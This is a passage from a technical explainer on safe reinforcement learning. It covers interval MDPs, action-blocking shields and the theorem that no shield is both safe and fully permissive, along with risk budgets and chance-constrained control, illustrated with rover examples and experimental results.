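Alternatively, the designer can track how much the transition probabilities vary within a region. For each action and each pair of regions, the designer calculates the lowest and highest probability of moving from the first to the second. The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The recursion then assumes the worst probabilities that the ranges allow.

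Finding the worst case is quick. Give every next region its lowest probability, then hand out what is left to the riskiest regions first. Suppose an action can lead to three regions:

| Next region | Its minimal risk | Range of probabilities | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 1 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 |

The worst-case risk is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Favouring the least risky regions instead gives 0.03, so the true risk of the action is between 0.03 and 0.19. The upper bound of 0.19 is valid for every point in the region, but it may be far too high, because there may be no single point with all the worst-case probabilities at once.

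Laurenti and Lahijanian show how much the size of the regions matters with an example in which a number starts between −0.25 and 0.25, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added at each of ten steps. The true probability that the number stays between −1 and 1 for all ten steps is 0.9884.

| Width of each region | Number of regions | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.751 |
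| 0.02 | 100 | 0.975 |

With 20 regions, the method guarantees only that the risk is at most about 25%, when the true risk is 1.2%. The guarantee provably converges to the true risk as the regions shrink, which isn't generally the case for barrier functions, the main alternative for continuous states. Getting close to the true risk takes a hundred regions in one dimension. The same spacing in four dimensions would take 100 million, and the program has to solve a small worst-case problem for every region and action at every step.

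Researchers are still working to make these calculations faster and more general. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) is a software package for value iteration on interval MDPs. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps both lower and upper values for tasks more complicated than avoiding a set of states.

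## Can a filter that judges one action at a time limit the total risk?

The minimal risk of an action is the probability of becoming unsafe if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The simplest shield blocks any action whose minimal risk is above a set limit. It needs no information about the agent's plans, so a designer can attach it to any learning algorithm. If the limit is zero, the shield keeps the whole run safe and never interferes with a safe agent. If the limit is higher, the total risk can still far exceed it, and Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can fully fix this problem.

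### When the accepted risk is zero

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) constructs the classical shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment. In each round the environment may pick any possible outcome, however unlikely, and the agent wins if it never becomes unsafe. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can always win. On a finite map, this is the zero-risk set from the previous section. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is in the winning region.

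One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Once it opens, up to 6 litres may flow in before it can close again, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

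An agent that starts in the winning region always has an allowed action and never leaves the region. The shield also blocks no safe policy. If it blocks an action, that action could lead outside the winning region, where every policy has a positive risk. Any policy that might take the action therefore has a positive total risk, which breaks a limit of zero. The shield can judge each action separately because the total risk is zero only if every action adds zero risk, whatever the agent does elsewhere.

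A designer can place the shield before or after the agent's decision. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it isn't allowed, which also works for an agent that has finished training. If the agent is still learning, the designer can either penalise the blocked action or credit it with the reward of its replacement. Both methods may leave unsafe actions in the final policy, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

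The classical shield uses only the set of possible outcomes, not their probabilities. This makes it robust to errors in those probabilities, but also so strict that it rules out the whole strip of sand above the crater.

This strictness can reduce the reward an agent earns. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery drone to fly among buildings in wind that pushed it off course 5% of the time. With a shield that accepted no risk over the next 20 steps, the drone learned to fly around a building. With a risk threshold of 3% or 5%, it learned to fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

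### Two patches of sand

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

where risk(s, a) is the score described above and V_min(s) is the score of the safest action. In this rule δ sets how strict the shield is. At δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it allows actions with up to twice the minimal risk, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. Because the comparison is relative, at least one action always remains, even where every action is dangerous.

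An example from Heck and colleagues shows how the risks of allowed actions can add up to too much. The rover has to cross a ledge at the end of its trip, with a 10% risk of falling. It first reaches a near patch of sand, then a far one. It can cross each patch with a 10% risk of sliding into a crater, or drive around the patch with no risk.

| Route | Total risk |
|---|---|
| around both patches | 10% |
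| across one patch | 19% |
| across both patches | 27.1% |

With a 20% limit on total risk, the rover may cross either patch but not both. At the near patch, crossing scores 19%, which is the total risk if the rover then drives around the far patch. Driving around scores 10%. With δ = 0.5 the shield allows the crossing, since half of 19% is less than 10%. At the far patch the scores are again 19% and 10%, so the shield allows that crossing too, and the total risk is 27.1%. Raising δ above 0.53 makes the shield block both crossings. Because the scores are the same at both patches, no value of δ allows exactly one crossing.

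The relative rule also has no fixed connection to the designer's limit. If the safest action has no risk, the rule blocks an action with a risk of one in a billion for any positive δ. If the safest action has a risk of 30%, the rule with δ = 0.5 allows an action with a risk of 60%.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may violate the safety requirement with high probability. They discuss a stricter shield, which would score each action as if the agent behaved as dangerously as possible afterwards. The score would then remain valid whatever the agent did next, but the shield might block every action in some states or be too restrictive to be useful.

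Their shield, which looked ten steps ahead, still helped considerably in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the agent has to collect dots without being caught by ghosts. Over 300 training episodes in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without it, and with four ghosts it never won either way. The researchers explain that ten steps are too few to keep the agent from being surrounded.

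### A limit that starts afresh at every step

Replacing the relative rule with an absolute threshold doesn't solve the problem. In the sand example, a shield that allows any action with a score of at most 20% also allows both crossings.

Könighofer and colleagues show the same problem in a task of four steps. At each step the agent can take a safe action A or an action B that fails 10% of the time, and the risk of failure over the whole task is limited to 10%. A shield with a 10% threshold allows B at every step, because the agent could still choose A from then on. An agent that always takes B fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

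They consider a shield that allows B only if the agent has not taken it before, and one that never allows B. They object that the first kind blocks actions because of past risks even when the agent has already survived them, and that such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Banning every action that could be part of an unsafe plan often leaves the agent with no allowed action. They therefore keep the forward-looking check and accept that an agent may exceed the limit.

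The limit covers the whole trip, as judged before departure, so a risk the rover has already survived still counts toward it. This is why a rover that has safely crossed the near patch may be treated differently from one that drove around it, even though both now face the same ground. If the operators sent out 1,000 rovers that all tried to cross both patches, they should expect to lose 271, when they had agreed to lose at most 200. A shield that allows a rover to cross either patch but not both therefore has to remember which route the rover took.

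Shields without this memory are still common. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that blocks actions whose risk exceeds a fixed threshold. If every action exceeds it, the library allows the least unsafe ones. The sample code sets a 5% threshold and looks 15 steps ahead. Suppose each step offers an action with an immediate 5% risk of failure, and an agent that survives it can continue safely. The shield allows this action every time, but an agent that always takes it has a 54% chance of failing within 15 steps.

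Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a similar threshold and fallback in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where the shield has to learn the transition probabilities. They explain that the shield ignores accumulated risk to keep the computation manageable.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues ask whether a shield with memory could do as well as the classical one. They call a shield safe if it turns every policy into one that meets the limit, and fully permissive if it leaves unchanged every policy that already meets the limit. The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state MDP in which no shield has both.

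In this example, the limit is 50%. The rover rolls down a bank and lands in a left or a right gully with equal probability. In either gully it can take a careful action, which leads to a safe place, or a risky one, which certainly leads into a pit.

| In the left gully | In the right gully | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0% | yes |
| risky | careful | 50% | yes |
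| careful | risky | 50% | yes |
| risky | risky | 100% | no |

Suppose a designer attaches a shield that is both safe and fully permissive to the policy in the last row. When this rover lands in the left gully and proposes the risky action, the shield either blocks or allows it.

- Suppose the shield blocks it. A rover that is risky on the left and careful on the right has a total risk of 50%, so the shield must not interfere with it. But when that rover lands on the left, its history and its proposed action are the same as those of the rover in the last row. The shield therefore blocks it as well, and is not fully permissive.
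- Suppose the shield allows it. The shield must then intervene on the right, because the total risk would otherwise be 100%. A rover that is careful on the left and risky on the right also has a total risk of 50%. When it lands on the right, its history and proposed action again match those of the rover in the last row, so the shield interferes with a safe policy.

Each case leads to a contradiction, so no such shield exists. Giving the shield a longer memory would not help. The limit applies to all possible trips together, but the shield's record covers only the trip the rover took, so it cannot include what the rover would have done in the gully where it did not land.

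The example adapts to other limits. For a 10% limit, the rover lands in each gully with probability 0.1 and reaches safety directly with probability 0.8. One risky gully then reaches the limit, and two exceed it.

The proof assumes that the shield must work for an unknown policy. If the rover had to declare in advance how much risk it would take in each gully, the shield could check the total before the rover set off. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this idea in a shield where the agent chooses a safety level for each possible next state.

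### Counting the risk taken so far

A designer who can't have both properties can keep one of them in full and settle for a weaker form of the other. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues never interferes with a safe policy. It keeps a running tally of the incurred risk, which is the extra risk the agent has taken compared with always choosing the safest action:

incurred risk = Σ_k Pr(h_k) · ( risk(s_k, a_k) − V_min(s_k) )

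The sum covers every step so far, including the action the agent proposes. Pr(h_k) is the probability of the path up to step k, given the agent's choices. The bracketed term is the extra risk of the action at that step. The shield allows the proposed action if the sum is at most ν − V_min(s_0), the difference between the risk limit and the minimal risk at the start. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions. The shield only needs to store the sum and the path's probability so far, not the whole path.

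In the sand example, the minimal risk is 10% and the limit is 20%, so the allowance is 10 percentage points. Crossing the near patch adds 19 − 10 = 9 points. The rover reaches the far patch with probability 0.9, so crossing there would add another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points. The total of 17.1 points exceeds the allowance, so the shield blocks the second crossing. If the rover drives around the near patch instead, its tally stays at zero and it may cross the far one.

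This shield never blocks a safe policy. Over every point of every path the policy might take, the same products of probability and extra risk add up to at most the policy's total risk minus the minimal risk. For a safe policy, that difference is within the allowance. Since none of the products is negative, the tally along any single path is within the allowance too.

The shield can be unsafe for the same reason, because it counts the risk along only one path. In the gully example, the allowance is 50 points. A risky action in either gully adds 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, so the shield allows both and the total risk is 100%. The shield guarantees only that the choices it allows along any one path could belong to some safe policy.

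An agent can even defeat the shield in the sand example by acting at random. Suppose the rover tosses a fair coin to decide whether to cross the near patch, and always crosses the far one. The coin toss adds 4.5 points to the tally whichever way it lands. Crossing the far patch then adds 4.5 points if the rover drove around the near one, and 4.05 if it crossed that one too. The tally never exceeds 9 points, so the shield never intervenes, but the total risk is 23.05%.

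In long episodes, the optimistic shield may block almost nothing. After 20 random transitions, each with two equally likely outcomes, any particular path has a probability of about one in a million, so even an action that is certain to be fatal adds only about 0.0001 percentage points to the total risk.

The pessimistic shield uses the opposite assumption. It starts from the risk of the most dangerous policy and tracks how much of it the agent has avoided. Once the agent has avoided enough that even the worst continuation would stay within the limit, the shield stops interfering. In the sand example, the worst policy has a risk of 27.1%, so the rover has to avoid at least 7.1 percentage points. Driving around the near patch avoids 8.1, after which the rover may cross the far patch. Crossing the near patch avoids nothing, so the shield blocks it, even though the total risk would be only 19%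 if the rover then avoided the far patch.

This shield is safe for every agent but can be almost as strict as the classical shield. In the gully example, it allows no risky action in either gully because it assumes the worst case for the gully where the rover did not land.

### Using the whole limit

A saturated shield is safe and can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the gully example, one saturated shield allows the risky action on the left and blocks it on the right, and another does the reverse. A third allows the risky action in each gully with a probability of at most 50%. The worst total risk is exactly 50% in all three. None is more permissive than another, since each allows policies that the others block, so the designer has to decide where the agent may take the risk.

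Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but for MDPs in general their proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no way to find one. Linear programming can do so if no path ever returns to an earlier state. For other cases they build shields that approach a saturated one:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take one entry from a log of the agent's behaviour, consisting of a history and the choice the agent made after it.
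3. Provisionally allow that choice after that history.
4. Calculate the highest total risk that any agent could reach using only allowed choices.
5. Keep the new permission if this risk is within the limit. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat with the next entry.

Every shield along the way is safe. The calculation in step 4 works backwards like the recursion for minimal risk, but uses the most dangerous allowed choice instead of the safest. The order of the log matters because a useless risk early in the log can leave no room for a useful one later. For example, if the left gully comes first, the shield allows the risky action there and has no risk left for the right gully.

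The offline version works from an existing log. The online version starts without data and adds each episode's choices when the episode ends. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, even if the choice would be acceptable, and may allow it from the next episode on.

Heck and colleagues show that adding a choice to the shield as soon as it passes a safety check, instead of waiting until the episode is over, can break the guarantee. Their example again uses the two gullies. Suppose the rover lands on the left and proposes the risky action. Adding this choice to the initial shield gives a worst-case risk of 50%, so the updated shield is safe and allows it. If the rover had landed on the right, the same check would have allowed the risky action there. A rover that proposes the risky action in both gullies is therefore always allowed to take it, and its total risk is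 100%.

Each updated shield is safe if the designer installs it before the trip and does not change it during the trip. The danger comes from choosing between shields after chance has decided where the rover lands. Updating only between trips avoids this because the rules for both gullies are fixed before the rover sets off.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit (15 states), a power manager that has to serve requests before its battery runs out (797 states), and two drone delivery tasks (1,859 and about 87,000 states). In each model they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. The minimal risk was zero in all four models, so the relative shield of Jansen and colleagues allowed no risk and behaved like the classical one. Heck and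 colleagues therefore also tested an additive version, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the minimal risk instead of their ratio.

For the greedy power manager with a risk limit of 0.01, the results were as follows.

| Shield | Risk | Actions allowed | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.479 | all | calculation |
| additive local | 0.479 | nearly all | calculation |
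| optimistic | 0.165 | nearly all | simulation |
| classical | 0 | 77.1% | calculation |
| pessimistic | 0 | 76.7% | simulation |
| online | 0.010 | 79.0% | simulation |
| offline | 0.010 | 79.2% | calculation |

The additive shield left the risk at almost 48 times the limit. The online and offline shields kept the risk within the limit, but because the limit was so low, they allowed only about two percentage points more actions than the classical shield. With a limit of 0.2, the online shield allowed 87.0% of actions.

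The simulated risks may not be comparable with the calculated ones. The optimistic shield let nearly every action through, yet its risk was only about a third of the unshielded agent's, probably because the simulated episodes stopped after 50 steps while the calculations covered longer trips. This doesn't undermine the main comparison, because the offline shield's risk of 0.010 was calculated.

The gains were much larger for some other greedy agents. In the corridor with a limit of 0.2, the classical shield allowed 2.0% of actions and the online shield allowed 93.6%. On the smaller drone map with the same limit, the classical shield allowed 20.7% and the online shield allowed 53.8%.

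In several cases the new shields gained little or did worse than a simpler one:

- For the random agent on the smaller drone map, the online shield allowed about 72% of actions at every limit, the same as the classical shield. A random agent rarely repeats a history, so permissions from earlier episodes seldom apply again.
- The timid agent on that map had a risk of only 0.014 without any shield. With a limit of 0.2, a fully permissive shield would have left it alone, but the online shield still blocked 19% of its actions.
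- For the greedy agent on the larger drone map with a limit of 0.2, the additive shield allowed 91.5% of actions at a risk of 0.139. The online shield allowed 73.3%. The simpler shield was better in this case, although nothing guaranteed in advance that it would meet the limit.

Heck and colleagues also tried an offline shield without memory, which allows the same actions in a state regardless of how the agent reached it. For the greedy agent on the smaller drone map with a limit of 0.2, this shield allowed 23.9% of actions, compared with 65.6% for the offline shield with memory. For the random power manager at the same limit, however, the shield without memory allowed nearly all actions, while the one with memory allowed only 84.1%. A shield with memory can distinguish between histories, but it must learn about each one separately.

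These comparisons measured allowed actions, not reward, and the agents' policies were fixed before the tests, so the results don't show how well an agent learns with an online shield. Könighofer and colleagues note that learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, as long as it doesn't change over time. The online shield, however, can change after every episode.

The computing requirements were moderate. In most cases the offline shield came close to its final share of allowed actions after 40,000 logged steps. With the greedy agents and a limit of 0.2, the classical shield handled between 2,200 and 2,900 decisions per second, including the simulation, and the online shield between 700 and 1,800. The online shield needed between 72 and 432 megabytes of extra memory, while the classical one needed at most 11. Longer episodes slow the online shield down because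 it stores and checks longer histories. On the smaller drone map, its speed fell from 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes, or less than four milliseconds per decision.

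## How can an agent earn reward while keeping to a fixed risk limit?

When the risk limit is above zero, an agent may take some risks. To earn as much reward as possible, it has to take them where they add the most reward, while keeping its total probability of becoming unsafe, across all possible paths, within the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make this possible by adding a number, the risk budget, to the state. This budget is the highest probability of becoming unsafe that the agent may still accept from that point on.

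### When the best policy has to remember

An agent needs only its state and the number of steps left to minimise risk, but it may need more information to earn reward as well.

*A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which an agent passes through either a safe or an unsafe state, with equal probability, and then arrives at the same junction. From there it can go to a goal, which gives no reward, or to another unsafe state, which gives a reward of 1. The probability that it reaches the goal without ever entering an unsafe state must be at least 0.4.

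An agent with memory always takes the reward if its trip has already failed, because it can no longer make that trip safe. If the trip is still safe, it goes to the goal 80% of the time and takes the reward the other 20%. This just meets the requirement and earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 on average. An agent without memory has to choose the goal 80% of the time whether or not the trip has failed, so it earns only 0.2 on average (the paper prints 0.1).

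Memory can help an agent even when every episode ends at the first unsafe step, leaving no earlier failure to remember. This is because most learning algorithms discount later rewards, while a failure counts the same whenever it happens. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that this mismatch can make the best policy change over time.

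Suppose a rover reaches a rock after either 2 or 10 steps, with equal probability. Collecting the rock earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and carries a 20% risk. With a risk limit of 10%, the rover can collect on at most half of its trips. If it remembers how many steps it took, it can collect only after 2-step trips, which earns 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.41, on average. If it knows only its position, its best option is to collect with probability 0.5 on every trip, which earns about 0.29 on average.

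### Dividing the budget between branches

Now suppose the rover rolls down a bank and lands in a left or right gully with equal probability. In the left gully, it can collect a rock at a 0.2 risk of falling into a pit. The right gully is safe but has nothing to collect. The limit on total risk is again 0.1.

| Budget on the left | Budget on the right | Average | What the rover may do |
|---|---|---|---|
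| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | always collect the rock |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | collect it half the time, by tossing a coin |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | nothing, because this division breaks the limit |

A shield that caps the risk of each action at 0.1 never lets the rover collect the rock, even though always collecting it would meet the risk limit. The first division lets the rover collect the rock by moving the right gully's share of the allowed risk to the left gully, where the rover can use it.

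The budget also replaces the memory of earlier risks. In the previous section's sand example, the limit was 20% and the rover faced two patches of sand, each with a 10% risk, followed by a ledge with an unavoidable 10% risk. If it crosses the near patch, it has a 10% chance of ending in the crater, where the budget has to be 1 because the rover is already unsafe. The budget q′ at the far patch must therefore satisfy

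0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′ ≤ 0.2

so q′ is at most 0.111. Crossing the far patch as well needs a budget of 0.19, so the rover has to drive around it, except in about one case in eight if it chooses at random. If it drove around the near patch instead, it still has the full 0.2 and may cross the far one. The ground is the same in both cases, and the budget tells the rover everything it needs to know about its route.

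Subtracting the risk already taken from the limit would leave a budget of 0.1 at the far patch, which is too strict because only 90% of rovers get that far.

### How the agent names its next budgets

The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues starts with an upper bound U(s) on the minimal risk of every state, calculated before training. The bound may be too high by at most a chosen ε. It must also pass the check from the section on minimal risk, which means that in every safe state some action leads to an average U no higher than the present one. (The paper's Algorithm 1 prints a maximum over policies where the definition of minimal risk has a minimum. The definition is the correct version.)

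Each state s is then paired with a budget q, which starts at the risk limit ν. At every step the agent chooses two things:

- a budget q′(s′) for every state s′ that might come next
- a probability w(a) for each ordinary action a

The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions. Every next budget must be at least U(s′), so that the agent never promises to take less risk than it can achieve. The budgets must also be coherent, which means that their average is no higher than the present budget:

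Σ_a w(a) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q

Chance then picks the next state, and the agent continues with the budget that it named for that state.

In the left gully, collecting the rock leads to the pit with probability 0.2 and to safe ground otherwise. The budget must be 1 in the pit and can be 0 on safe ground, so the average is 0.2. The agent may therefore always collect the rock if q = 0.2, and may collect it with probability 0.5 if q = 0.1.

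The agent always has an allowed choice, because it can set the next budgets to U and take the action that gives them the lowest average, which is at most U(s) and so at most q.

A neural network needs a fixed set of outputs, but the acceptable probabilities w depend on the state and budget. So in the implementation, the agent names a first choice and a fallback action. If the first choice fits the budget, the agent takes it. If only the fallback fits, the program mixes the two, giving the first choice as much probability as the budget allows. If neither fits, the program uses an average of the action mixes that do fit. Mixing two actions is enough because the budget imposes only one inequality.

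### What the theorems guarantee

The safety theorem covers any policy that chooses from accepted options based on the state and the budget. Under such a policy, the probability that the agent becomes unsafe over an infinite horizon is at most ν.

The proof shows by induction that the remaining risk never exceeds the budget. From a safe state, the risk over zero steps is 0, which is no higher than any budget. If the risk over n steps is at most q′(s′) from every next state, then the risk over n + 1 steps is at most the average of those budgets, which is at most q by coherence. The bound holds for every n, so it also holds in the limit. At the start q equals ν, which gives the theorem.

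This argument doesn't depend on the reward or on how good the policy is. An untrained agent that chooses at random among the accepted options is as well protected as a trained one. The induction also holds if the agent changes its policy during a trip, because every accepted choice keeps the average budget from rising. By contrast, updating the online shield of Heck and colleagues during a trip could break its guarantee.

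The optimality theorem has three parts:

1. The enlarged problem always has a best policy that uses only the present state and budget and never chooses at random between accepted options. (An option can itself be a mix of two actions.)
2. If U is exactly the minimal risk, this policy earns as much as any safe policy in the original problem, including policies with unlimited memory.
3. If U is slightly too high, the reward approaches that optimum as U approaches the minimal risk, provided that some policy has a total risk strictly below ν.

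The second part holds because any safe policy can pass the shield if the agent names, for each next state, the policy's actual risk from that state. These risks are coherent because a policy's current risk is the average of its risks one step later.

The condition in the third part, called Slater's condition, leaves room for error. If the minimal risk at the start and the limit are both exactly 0.1, an upper bound of 0.1001 on that risk exceeds the limit, and the agent can't start.

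These results concern the best policy that exists, but do not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find it. The enlarged problem can also be harder to learn, because the agent has to set a budget for every possible next state.

### How the method performed

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined their shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a neural network's policy in small steps. They compared it with PPO without a shield, with PPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts an adjustable penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward, and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits expected cost.

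| Task | What the agent has to avoid | States | Risk limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| media streaming | using the fast refill more than 20 times in 40 steps | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| colour bomb, small grid | bombs | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| colour bomb, large grid | bombs, with targets that change | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| bridge crossing, two versions | lava | 400 each | 0.01 | 200,000 |
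| Pacman | a ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

On the bomb and bridge grids, a move went in a random wrong direction 10% or 4% of the time. In Pacman, the agent collected coins spread over a 15 by 19 maze. Each coin doubles the number of possible states because it may be present or taken. But coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the agent, so the researchers omitted them when calculating the minimal risk, leaving 100,000 states. The designer therefore needs to know only the dynamics that affect safety.

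The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. Its average reward reached 1, or almost 1, on all the bomb and bridge grids, where reaching a target gives a reward of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO. The difference was much larger on the bridge grids, where the unshielded agent immediately learned to go straight ahead, while the shielded one had to find a longer route past the lava.

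PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the constraint but earned much less reward than the shielded agent. The researchers suggest that both algorithms converge slowly when the limit is strict, so they raised it to 0.5 and averaged over three runs instead of ten. CPO then found the best policy on the small bomb grid and in media streaming while staying roughly within the limit, but it took longer than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either environment. Neither algorithm converged within a million steps on the large bomb grid or the two bridge grids.

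The shield has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the transition probabilities, while the other algorithms have to learn from experience. In media streaming, 25,000 steps make only 625 episodes. An agent at the limit of 0.001 would average fewer than one violation over that many episodes, so its own record would hardly show whether it was meeting the limit. According to the appendix, the two constrained algorithms also had a looser limit of 0.01 for this task, which should have helped their reward if it had any effect.

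The experiments show that knowing the dynamics is very useful, and that PPO can handle the extra budget choices. They do not compare the method with others that also know the dynamics, such as earlier shields or linear programming. On an 81-state grid, a linear program could have calculated the best achievable reward exactly.

### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can both keep every agent within a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 and leave every safe policy unchanged. The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues seems to do both, but it differs in requiring the agent to commit itself before its next state is drawn at random.

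In the example behind the theorem, the limit was 50%, and the risky action in either gully always led to failure. With risk budgets, the rover must assign each gully a budget while it is still at the top of the bank. To take the risky action in only one gully, it assigns 1 to that gully and 0 to the other. To take it in both, it would have to assign 1 to each. The average would then be 1, which is over the limit, so the shield rejects these budgets before the rover moves.

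When a rover is in the left gully, an ordinary shield can't distinguish a rover that is risky only there from one that is risky in both gullies. With risk budgets, the rover has to divide its risk between both gullies, including the one where it never lands. A rover that is risky only in the left gully has assigned the right one a budget of 0, while a rover that is risky in both can't assign budgets that cover its plan.

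This commitment makes the method less convenient than an ordinary shield. A designer can't attach it to a finished agent that only outputs actions, because somebody has to supply the budgets. Heck and colleagues therefore describe it as a way to train policies that account for their own safety budget.

With the risk-budget method, the agent learns from the rewards how best to divide the risk, whereas saturated shields require the designer to decide.

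### Simpler rules for setting budgets

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't check whether its budgets are coherent. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the known model with a learned estimate of the lowest expected cost of each action. The agent assigns one budget to each action, and a fixed rule gives each next state its estimated minimum cost plus an equal share of the remaining budget.

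In the rock example, both gullies have a minimal risk of 0, so this rule gives each a budget of 0.1. The rover can then collect the rock only half the time. The optimality proof therefore covers only deterministic environments, where the budget goes to a single next state. The safety guarantee limits expected cost and depends on how accurate the learned estimate is.

The same paper explains why a running total of the cost so far is a poor substitute for a budget. In its example, the best policy chooses a high-cost action and a low-cost action equally often, and its expected cost equals the limit of 0.5. The total cost of a path that begins with the high-cost action exceeds the limit, so a rule that applies the limit to each path forbids that path.

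A designer can also set the risk budgets based only on the time step. *RECREG* (2026) gives step t a budget ε_t and requires the budgets to sum to at most the total limit. If a backup policy meets the limit from every starting state, the shielded agent does too, by the union bound. This method needs no learning and works over an infinite horizon if the budgets shrink fast enough.

The schedule's drawback is that it doesn't depend on where the rover is. Dividing a limit of 0.1 equally over 50 steps allows a risk of 0.002 per step, but collecting the rock carries a risk of 0.2. Even if the designer saves the whole 0.1 for the step when the rover is in a gully, a check made in the left gully still rejects the 0.2 risk. Ni and Kamgarpour also object that the best way to divide the limit between steps is hard to find.

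### One price for all risk

A designer can also solve the problem exactly without risk budgets, by adding a marker to the state that records whether the trip has already failed. This turns the risk limit into an ordinary limit on expected cost. Ni and Kamgarpour use a marker with three values, which record whether the trip has failed, is still safe, or has safely reached the goal. They prove that the enlarged problem has a best policy that depends only on the state, the marker and the time, even when policies with a longer memory are allowed. Like the third part of the optimality theorem above, this result assumes that some policy keeps the risk strictly below the limit.

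To find that policy, the designer puts a price λ on failure and maximises

expected reward − λ · Pr(failure)

A larger λ gives a safer policy. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* raises and lowers λ until the policy just meets the limit. Suppose that trying to collect the rock earns 1 on average and that the limit is now 0.05. If λ is below 5, the attempt is worth its 20% risk, so the rover always tries and its total risk is 0.1. If λ is above 5, it never tries and has no risk. At 5, both policies are equally good, so the rover can toss a fair coin before the trip and follow one of them throughout, which gives a total risk of 0.05. The paper proves that a random choice between two such policies is always enough.

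The search for λ reaches the best policy only in the limit. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces this search with two linear programs solved in sequence, which give an exact answer if there are finitely many states and actions. An earlier exact method, in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022), was hard to compute because the state had to include a whole function.

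For a small model with a known reward, linear programming is better because it needs no training and gives an exact result. But it has to handle safety and reward together, so for Pacman its model would have to include all the states that the coins add. The budget method calculates risk without the coins and leaves the reward to the learning algorithm.

An agent that is still learning the right λ has no guarantee of staying within the risk limit, because it breaks the limit if λ is too low. A coherent budget, by contrast, keeps the agent within the limit from its first episode.

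### When failure is cheaper than success

A policy can meet its risk limit and still choose actions that are likely to be unsafe. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* warns that the best policy may do this if all the safe actions earn little reward.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) give an example with two actions in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. The first has zero cost and always fails, while the second has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses each action half the time. Half its attempts are therefore certain to fail, although always choosing the second action would raise the success rate to 50%.

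One method minimises only the cost of safe trips, on the grounds that the cost of a failed trip is often irrelevant, such as the battery use of a drone that has crashed. This requires adding the cost so far to the state. In a test, a simulated delivery robot had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. The standard policy sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. Over 1,000 simulations, its successful trips cost 21.8 on average, compared with 19.7 for the new policy. Failed trips may cost more under the new policy, since it ignores their cost.

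A risk budget doesn't prevent an agent from failing deliberately. An agent with a budget of 0.1 may drive into a crater on one trip in ten if that saves enough energy, and the safety theorem still holds. The designer has to remove the incentive through the reward, for example by making the penalty for crashing larger than anything the agent could save.

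## What can be proved when states are continuous?

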